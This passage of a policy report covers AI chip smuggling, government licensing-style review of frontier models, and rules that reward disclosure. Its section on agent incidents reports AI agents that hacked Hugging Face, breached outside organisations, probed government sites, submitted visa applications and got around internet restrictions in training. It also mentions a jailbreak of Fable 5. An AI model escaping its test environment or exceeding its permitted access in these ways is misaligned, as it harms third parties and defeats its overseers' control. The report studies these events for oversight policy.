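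In the Super Micro case, servers worth $510 million allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. Prosecutors say an intermediary company spent $2.5 billion on servers in 2024 and 2025, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. They believe most of the intermediary's servers ended up in China, but have not put a figure on the total. Some press accounts describe the full $2.5 billion as smuggling.

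In several of these cases, a company in a third country allegedly claimed that it would use the chips itself, then passed them on to China. The first sale looked lawful, and the deception could be discovered only by checking where the chips were afterwards. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants also deceived inspectors. A regulator that licensed AI training could face the same problem if a cloud customer named someone else as the user of the chips it rented.

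Enforcement has been limited. In 2025, Grunewald and Fist reported that BIS had only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. They calculated that smugglers' profits from three reported cases were probably more than twice the bureau's yearly enforcement budget. Investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can often trace earlier shipments, but by then those chips are already in China.

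Other governments have started to help, partly by enforcing their own laws. Singapore does not enforce American export controls, but it has charged four people and four companies with fraud for allegedly telling server suppliers that Singaporean firms would be the end users, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. Malaysian customs seized 72 servers in June 2026 and another 30 in October, all falsely declared as ordinary components. Their final destination is still unknown, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*.

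### Megaspeed and Nvidia

Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company, began in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. It became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg's reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. The gap is strong grounds for an investigation, but it does not show where the processors went, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none were diverted.

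The Information, a technology news outlet, has made the larger allegation that a network linked to Megaspeed moved around 240,000 Nvidia chips into China, but Reuters could not verify this. Megaspeed says it follows the law, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*. The government's joint statement on the criminal investigation announced no charges against the company or its former chief executive, Alice Huang.

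The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on a list of firms it would not sell to. A New York Times examination, republished in The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, found that more than $800 million worth of equipment containing Nvidia chips still went to Megaspeed over roughly the next eight months. It also found that only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on export compliance.

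The Malaysian seizures suggest that the size of AI servers is not much of an obstacle to smuggling them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", arguing that the servers were too large and heavy to smuggle.

A chip company gets paid whether its customer keeps the chips or resells them. Grunewald and Fist point out that exporting without a licence is a crime only if the exporter does it wilfully, and that BIS has been reluctant to use its power to fine companies that break the rules unknowingly. A seller therefore has little reason to ask questions that could lose it a sale. The November rule is meant to change this by requiring exporters to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, and by treating a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign.

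Megaspeed became a political issue on 29 October 2026, when the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered Alice Huang a Chinese intelligence asset. It also reported that she had a close relationship with Jensen Huang (no relation). According to Lau and colleagues, Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair on 8 November and resigned on 12 November, but the board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump lobbied it. Beijing called the espionage claims unfounded.

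On the day of his return, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The Treasury Secretary had said that four agencies wanted the listing earlier but Commerce held back. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

### Checking where a chip is

Grunewald and Fist propose that chips should be able to prove they are not in China. In a common design, a server at a known location sends the chip a coded challenge, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. If the reply takes t seconds, the distance d in kilometres from the server must satisfy:

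d ≤ 300,000 × t / 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. For a chip near the Chinese border, for example in northern Vietnam, the server would have to be much closer and the reply much faster to rule out China. A smuggler can delay a reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. The main technical danger is that someone extracts the chip's key and uses it to reply from another place.

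BIS could require owners to pass such checks regularly as a condition of their licence. Inspectors could then investigate chips that failed to reply, though a missing reply might only mean that the chip was broken or switched off. The check would not show who was using the chip, so it would do nothing about remote access. Unlike the renewable permits described earlier, it would also leave a smuggled chip working.

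The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for location checks on chips, points out that the Trump administration tells officials in its AI plan to explore such checks. Nvidia announced in November that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* suggests measures that need no new technology, such as certifying distributors and requiring sellers to use approved shipping companies.

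### The defence bill

Supporters hope to pass several chip measures as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October 2026 the House of Representatives had passed its version and a Senate committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The Senate version includes three chip bills (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

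The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a security mechanism that helps detect smuggling. The text that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose this requirement and lets it choose between location checks, on-site audits and other methods (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits instead of surprise ones, which could give the owner time to move evidence.

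According to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026), the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review sales of advanced chips to China before they go ahead, much as it reviews major arms sales. A revised version would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. The MATCH Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

The Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader who is due to replace him in January both support adding chip restrictions to the bill, which was still under negotiation at the start of December. In 2025 the Senate passed another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, as part of the defence bill, but negotiators removed it after the White House objected. The Senate's AI OVERWATCH Act, as a standalone bill, has been in committee since April, according to LegiScan's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026).

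### Whether the controls work

Jensen Huang argues that export controls help Chinese competitors by forcing their customers to buy domestically, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*. A former congressman makes a similar case in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He voted in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions, and says the rule led foreign manufacturers to develop satellites with no American parts. He also points to Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, which shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The semiconductor industry's trade association calls the proposed chip-security mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

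Supporters can answer that the number of processors is misleading, because Huawei's are less powerful. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. Chinese developers can therefore remain short of computing power even if Huawei gains much of the Chinese market. The satellite comparison is also weaker where China's suppliers depend on foreign memory and chipmaking equipment, since the United States and its allies can restrict those too.

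CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* argues that controls may work for chipmaking machines, which are heavy and hard to install, but that chips are small and easy to hide. It also warns that lost sales leave American companies less money for research. The smuggling estimates support the first point, but they do not show that controlling chips is useless. Smugglers still have to pay intermediaries and risk seizures, and they cannot rely on Nvidia for repairs.

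The amount of smuggling cannot settle this dispute, because without controls there would have been no smuggling, but Chinese companies would probably have bought many more American chips openly. Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls, according to Epoch AI. Since 2022, about 10% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China, including chips made there. Nobody knows what that share would have been under free trade, or how quickly Huawei would have grown.

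Smuggling grew after the rules tightened in October 2023, and the Financial Times reported more than $1 billion of smuggled chips between April and July 2025, while the H20 restrictions were in force. This timing suggests that the restrictions encouraged smuggling, but demand for AI chips was rising everywhere and journalists were looking harder for smugglers, which could also explain the reported growth.

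Loosening the controls has not clearly shown their effect on smuggling either. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted imports to protect its own industry. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall at first, but Epoch AI could not tell whether it recovered when legal H20 sales did not resume.

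## How AI developers have behaved under controls already in force

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied the export rules it uses for AI chips to two finished AI models, and their developer took both offline. China has approved public chatbots one by one since 2023. These controls, and several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, are direct evidence of what developers tell officials and when. Most of this evidence concerns products that the public could already use, so it shows less about models that companies keep in-house.

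### An order that disclaimed licensing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. It gave Mythos to selected partners first so they could strengthen their defences, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order stated that nothing in that section authorised mandatory licences or permits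 for new models.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this design would leave gaps in the government's coverage if major developers declined to take part. Those that did take part could face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and test results. The government would also hold sensitive details about many models in its own systems, which could attract hackers.

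### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. An official later told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

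On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a licence to export either model or give any foreign person access to it, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it suspended both models for everyone.

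The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The concern turned out to be a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used one to make Fable 5 identify software flaws, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to Tech Policy Press. A senior Commerce official would neither confirm nor deny a press report on Jassy's role when a member of Congress later asked about it, S&P Global reports.

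The administration says Anthropic did not respond seriously to Amazon's concerns (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The official quoted by Transformer added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. This second reason would have applied even if Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak immediately.

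Anthropic disputed the danger in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reporting that in its own tests several weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. The company says researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined Fable's safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong.

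Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the letter arrived.

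Lutnick announced that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Four weeks earlier, the President had said that no approval was required.

### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. It showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a general release on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes these events and argues that OpenAI must have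 noticed what had just happened to Anthropic.

No public document required OpenAI to wait. The think tank treats the Anthropic order as an implicit threat to every other developer. De Mooy similarly thinks the laboratories probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. The timing supports this, although OpenAI may also have agreed that a gradual release was sensible.

### Was it legal, and was it fair?

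The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Using one to restrict access to an AI model was new. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter sent to Lutnick on 18 June, said that this appeared to be a significant extension of export controls and raised questions for the whole AI industry.

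Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the department had the authority. The export rules treat a company's release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But Fable 5's users send questions and get answers, and never see the weights or the code. The department has traditionally regarded cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on Fable's answers, so access gives them some of the technology. The essay finds this argument weak because, under the department's own guidance, potential access to technology is not a release.

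The department also relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses in a few countries, including China and Russia, but its letter covered foreigners of every nationality. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, while Anthropic complied and negotiated.

Critics from different political camps objected to the procedure more than to the idea of reviewing models. Transformer accepts that governments should probably oversee truly dangerous models, but calls this version arbitrary because it came after a release and had no agreed threshold. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes a formal approval agency for AI but argues that the informal system is in some ways worse, because the Food and Drug Administration must at least give technical grounds and allow appeals, while Anthropic had to get its models back through private talks.

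The administration's motives are also in dispute. It was already in court with Anthropic over the Defense Department's attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk. The Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have acted the same way against Mythos, but thinks this one's history of conflict with Anthropic makes it hard to trust. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models under a statute with clear and fair procedures.

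### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House then declined to publish the framework or disclose who had seen it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and who had access to it.

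People briefed on the framework described parts of it to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The government would store the models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them. Fear that someone will steal the model is one of the main reasons a developer might refuse access, and these precautions address it.

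The framework would also leave officials knowing less because it excludes open-weight models. A developer could avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, and no later order could reverse that release. For most companies this would be an expensive way to escape 30 days of testing, because they earn money by keeping their best models closed. The exclusion matters more for a company that already planned to publish.

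Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which spares the government from testing models that will change. But a company may use a model internally for months before the model is ready for release, and a model it never intends to release would not reach the testers.

Fortune (2026) reports that smaller laboratories complained that they could not read the rules. Under the framework, a small company may not know that it should ask. Secrecy does have one advantage for the government, which is that developers cannot adjust a model to score just below a threshold they don't know. De Mooy's proposal for public limits would keep some of this advantage because the tests would stay classified.

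The government has also become less open about what it finds. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre has stopped publishing its research and that officials recently asked it to report informally to a White House office. Developers who submit a model therefore cannot easily see how officials treated earlier ones. The centre has no permanent director and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

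### Does it pay to tell officials early?

Anthropic had not hidden Fable 5. By its own account, it spent the weeks before the launch testing the safeguards with the US government, the British government's AI Security Institute and private organisations. This openness did not protect it from the order, but it had reportedly refused a request to wait, so the government may have been punishing the refusal rather than the disclosure.

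OpenAI told officials about GPT-5.6 and accepted their request, and the model was restricted for 12 days before launch. Anthropic's Fable 5 was shut down for 19 days after launch. Customers who had never had access to GPT-5.6 lost much less than those who had built products on Fable 5. This comparison suggests that developers benefit from talking to officials early and doing what they ask. But these are only two cases, the companies had different relations with the administration, and OpenAI could learn from what had happened to Anthropic.

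Early disclosure also lets the government ask for a delay. A developer has to weigh a likely short delay against a less likely but more disruptive shutdown. Both are hard to estimate because nobody outside the process knows what officials will object to. Published criteria would make the choice easier, and they would mostly help developers whose models would pass.

Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models and belongs to its cyber-defence programme, made the finding that triggered the shutdown. After the shutdown, Anthropic opened a programme for security researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5. Other developers could instead conclude that outside testers are a danger to them and restrict who may examine a model or discuss the results.

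Anthropic also promised the government more information than before. It offered earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, notice of significant jailbreaks, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for the tests. The threat of losing its product seems to have led the company to disclose more, or at least promise to.

The duty to notify depends on the word "significant", and the company has reason to read it narrowly after one jailbreak report led to its product's removal from the market. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for scoring jailbreaks. Under the current proposal, a jailbreak scores higher if it gives an attacker abilities that existing tools don't, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to turn into a real attack and is easy to find. A shared scale would make it harder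 to dismiss a serious jailbreak as minor, but the companies that would have to report jailbreaks are also writing the scale.

There is little sign that the order led any company to keep a model in-house. OpenAI postponed a general release and then went ahead with it, and Anthropic's two statements describe only its efforts to bring its models back. This is weak evidence, since a company that withheld a model because of the order would not need to announce it. Keeping Fable 5 in-house would not have avoided the government's restrictions entirely, because the letter also covered foreign employees. Such a restriction would disrupt a laboratory with many foreign researchers even if it had no customers.

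### When AI agents broke into other systems

During 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, repeatedly accessed external systems that their developers had not meant them to touch. A developer can be slow to report such an incident because it noticed the incident late or because it waited after noticing. A legal deadline for reporting shortens only the second delay. Where dates are known, they are given below to help separate the two.

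| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned | Who disclosed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Attack on 16 July, OpenAI's role by 26 July | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | 30 July at the latest | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents probe US government sites | Summer | 25 September at the latest | By 25 September | OpenAI |
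| OpenAI's agent gets around internet restrictions during training | 20 September | 25 September at the latest | By 25 September | OpenAI |

The Hugging Face case is the clearest example of slow detection. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems three days after it ended. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in a test that was supposed to keep them isolated from one another. METR, the evaluation group, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

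OpenAI's role became public within six days of the company learning of it. If the FRONTIER Act had been law and the attack had counted as a loss of control, the Act's 72-hour deadline would have required a report to the government by 23 July. The deadline would not have affected the first nine days, but better monitoring of the agents might have, as might a way for victims of an attack to ask AI developers to check their own logs.

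The Anthropic breaches took longer to become public. They occurred in badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company disclosed them at the end of July, about three to four months after the earliest breach. These dates alone don't show whether Anthropic was slow to discover the breaches or slow to disclose them. Slow discovery would be more likely if the company believed its tests were sealed off from the internet, because it would have had less reason to look for damage outside them.

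OpenAI made its two September disclosures together. The Associated Press linked OpenAI's pause in training its latest models to the probing of government sites over the summer, while OpenAI attributed it in its own report to the incident of 20 September. The public learned of that incident within five days, but took weeks to learn of the earlier one. Either OpenAI had improved its monitoring since July or the September incident was easier to spot.

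On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood published reports on the Hugging Face attack. Senator Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September. On 30 September, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the agency's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the disclosure cannot have caused it. Even so, a developer could see that the companies with the most publicised incidents also faced the most questions.

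### A warning without a deadline

That autumn, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI. In October, its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

The warning did not specify what counted as a delay. California's law sets deadlines for reporting critical incidents, but there was no federal equivalent. The task force might consider a company late for spending two weeks establishing what happened, even if the company thought it was being careful. Companies may respond by reporting everything immediately, which would leave officials to sort through many incomplete accounts, or by reporting only what outsiders are likely to discover.

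Emil Michael, a Defense Department official and vice-chair of the task force, is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's charter, which it adopted on 15 October, gave it until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. In early November Michael said it would publish the laws that already apply to AI laboratories within a week or two, according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*.

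### China's approval of public chatbots

China has the longest-running system of prior approval for AI services. Its Interim Measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost any chatbot open to the public. English translations usually call the approval procedure "registration" or "filing", but it works as a licence because a company cannot lawfully launch a covered service until the regulator accepts the filing.

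The company first tests its own training data and model, then applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Provincial officials review the documents and try out the model before the national office makes the final decision. Technical requirements issued in 2024 set numerical standards for the company's own tests:

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Standard |
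|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to a bank of test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last standard stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. Much of the testing concerns political content, along with discrimination, privacy and other harms. A company would find it hard to deceive the regulator about these for long, because anyone with an account can ask the chatbot a forbidden question after launch. A model's ability to help with a weapon or speed up AI research is much less visible. A company can also meet the Chinese standards by adding filters, without changing what the underlying model can do.

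The regulator had approved 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. Developers who build an app on an approved model can use a simpler local procedure, and 105 apps and features had gone through it by the end of 2024. The regulator publishes approvals but not refusals, so its totals cannot show how strict it is or how many companies gave up.

Companies waiting for approval restricted access to their chatbots. Baidu, a Chinese search company, opened its Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 and to everyone on 31 August, once it had approval. While it waited, it announced the model and showed it to investors and the press.

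Regulators have relied heavily on app stores to deal with unapproved services. Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store at the start of August 2023, shortly before the rules took effect, and told developers that they needed a permit. In the first stage of a national campaign that began in April 2025, the Cyberspace Administration reported action against more than 3,500 AI products. That total includes unregistered services as well as software targeted for other reasons, such as making fake nude images. It still suggests that many small developers had ignored the rules or hoped to go unnoticed.

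The measures do not apply to companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a frontier model and use it for its own research without this approval. The high number of registered services is evidence that companies will seek a licence when they need one to reach customers, but it provides no evidence about whether they would seek one for internal use.

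### India's two-week permission rule

In a short-lived advisory on 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology also told online platforms that they needed the government's "explicit permission" to offer Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. It told them to report on their compliance within 15 days. The advisory came about a week after Google's Gemini chatbot angered the government with its answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

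Start-up founders and investors protested that the advisory's requirement to get permission would slow them down. Within days, the minister responsible replied that it was meant only for large platforms, though its text did not exempt start-ups. Lawyers also questioned whether an advisory could make such a requirement binding. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the requirement and instead asked companies to label unreliable models.

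Two weeks was too short to show whether developers would have applied for permission, withdrawn their models or ignored the request. A developer needed permission only if its model was unreliable or under-tested, and the developer was usually the best-informed judge of that. If the wording had lasted, a developer could have avoided the requirement by declaring its testing complete, while one that honestly described its model as experimental would have had to wait for permission.

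### The European compute threshold

The European Union's extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations began to apply in August 2025. A company could try to avoid them by training just below that threshold, or by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding it. De Mooy warns that developers can structure their computation to stay under a threshold, and Pistillo and Villalobos describe ways developers could exploit one, but neither source shows that a company has done so. There is still no documented case of the European rule changing how a company trains its models.

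Some strong models fall below the threshold, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. DeepSeek published its model in January 2025, months before the duties applied, and had a strong reason to limit its use of computing power because American export controls restricted its supply of chips. OpenAI released its model three days after the duties began, so it must have trained the model before then, though it knew the duties were coming. Both models are at half the threshold or less, and a company trying to make its model as capable as possible without crossing the threshold would probably come closer to it.

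Economists look for this kind of behaviour in tax records by checking whether an unusual number of people report incomes just below the point where a higher rate begins. A similar test for AI would compare the number of models trained with slightly fewer than 10^25 operations to the number trained with slightly more. Few models were over the threshold at the end of 2024, and developers often do not publish exact figures, so outside estimates could easily place a model on the wrong side. The European Commission is in a better position to run the test because it can demand the training records.

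Companies have opposed the European rules openly in other ways. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the duties for general-purpose models, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies were still bound by the law, and their decisions concealed nothing from the Commission.

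## Rules that reward disclosure

Some regulators try to give companies more reason to report a violation than to hide it. They lower the penalty for companies that come forward, protect employees who report their employers, or pay those employees a share of the fine. Researchers have measured the effects of several of these schemes in competition, environmental and fraud law. AI laws include similar reporting duties and employee protections, but few offer companies a lower penalty for coming forward.

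### Leniency for price-fixing

Companies that secretly agree on prices form a cartel, which is a crime in the United States. In August 1993 the Justice Department changed its leniency programme so that the first company to report a cartel automatically escapes criminal charges if no investigation has begun. The first company to report can sometimes qualify even after an investigation has begun. Its executives are also protected if they cooperate, but prosecutors can still charge everyone else. Applications rose from about one a year to about two a month by 2005.

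More leniency applications do not prove that there was less price-fixing, because an agency may uncover more cartels when it gets better at finding them or when there are more to find. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) used the timing of discoveries to separate the two explanations.

Suppose there are 100 secret cartels, 20 new ones form each year, none breaks up on its own, and the authority discovers 20% of all secret cartels each year. Discoveries then stay at 20 a year. If a reform raises the discovery rate to 30%, discoveries jump to 30 in the first year and drift back towards 20 as the backlog shrinks. If the reform also cuts the number of new cartels to 12 a year, discoveries fall below 20 by the fourth year and settle at 12. If price-fixing rises and nothing else changes, discoveries instead climb slowly and stay high.

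Miller applied a model of this kind to all the cartel charges that American prosecutors brought over 20 years. Cartel discoveries rose around the time of the reform and later fell below their earlier level, which fits better detection and fewer new cartels. His estimates imply that the reform raised the detection rate by roughly 60% and cut cartel formation by a similar proportion.

This is good evidence for leniency, but it comes from one reform in one country, without a comparison group. In 1990 Congress had also raised the maximum fine for companies from $1 million to $10 million, which may have discouraged some cartels. The economist Steffen Brenner found no evidence that the European Commission's first leniency programme, from 1996, made price-fixing harder. In laboratory experiments, leniency generally reduces the number of cartels, though in some experiments the remaining cartels charge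 higher prices.

A fall in leniency applications is also hard to interpret. *The future of leniency programmes* (OECD, 2023) reports that applications in OECD member countries and other participating jurisdictions fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021. Companies may have formed fewer cartels, or they may have decided that confessing was no longer in their interest, for example because customers could sue them afterwards.

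Cartel leniency also relies on each member's fear that another will confess first and leave it to face the charges. A developer acting alone with an undeclared model has no such partner. An AI law could create a similar race by offering protection to whichever cloud company, contractor or employee who knows about the project reports it first.

### Companies that audit themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its Audit Policy in 1995 to encourage companies to look for their own violations. EPA fines have two parts. One recovers what the company gained by breaking the rule, and the other, the gravity component, punishes the company. The EPA waives the whole gravity component if a company finds a violation through regular audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60. It waives 75% of that component if the company finds the violation some other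 way. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious harm.

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared about 3,400 violations that companies reported under the policy between 1994 and 1999 with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations and 17% of the others. The average fine for a self-reported violation, before any discount, was $5,674, compared with $17,800 in the EPA's administrative cases and $527,236 in its court cases.

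A simple calculation may explain why companies reported such small faults. Let F be the full fine, x the share of it that is punishment, and p the chance that the EPA would find the violation anyway. A company that reports pays F(1 − x), while one that stays silent expects to pay pF. Reporting is cheaper when:

x > 1 − p

Whether reporting a violation pays depends on the share of the fine that is punishment, not on the fine's size. The telephone company GTE reported 600 violations, most of them failures to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. Punishment made up 98% of its fine, so by reporting, GTE avoided $2.38 million and paid only $52,264. At that share, reporting pays if the chance of discovery is above 2%. For a factory that has saved a lot of money by not installing a filter, punishment might be only half the fine, and the factory would report only if the chance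 of discovery was above 50%.

A developer that has profited from an unlicensed model is in the same position as the factory. A reduced penalty would give the developer little reason to come forward if the authority also took back the profits.

Pfaff and Sanchirico's comparison has limits. Fines are a rough measure of harm, and about half the ordinary cases had no recorded fine. The policy also excludes serious harm, which guarantees part of the difference. But the results show that a regulator cannot judge such a scheme by counting reports.

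Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied what happened after companies reported their own violations. They matched 688 industrial sites that had reported violations with others in the same industry with the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. The full sample contained 19,986 sites. After reporting, the sites had 20% fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals than the comparison group, and inspectors visited them 17% less often.

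Nearly all the improvement came from sites with clean records, where accidental releases fell by 23%. Sites with recent violations showed no clear improvement, and inspectors did not visit them any less often. In the published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short concluded that the companies had improved enough to justify the lighter inspections.

The companies chose whether to report, so those that did may have differed from the others in ways the matching missed. For example, a new safety manager might both report old violations and prevent new accidents. The sites also supplied their own figures on toxic releases, so part of the decline could reflect less complete reporting.

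Less frequent inspections could also weaken the scheme. Toffel and Short note that companies were more likely to report violations if regulators had recently scrutinized them more closely. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes Short's later finding that watching companies is more effective than warning them at making them keep their promises. A discount therefore seems to work alongside inspections but is a poor substitute for them.

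### Pilots' mistakes and illegal exports

The Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected confidential reports from American pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers since 1976. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration because pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before it shares the reports.

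A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. This immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate acts, and it does not apply to anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, but that number does not measure how often pilots make mistakes, because pilots decide what to report and the immunity gives them a particular reason to report errors that a controller has probably noticed. Toffel and Short quote the Government Accountability Office, which found in 2004 that neither the FAA nor NASA had a formal programme to measure how well the system worked, so there is better evidence that the system is popular than that it improves safety.

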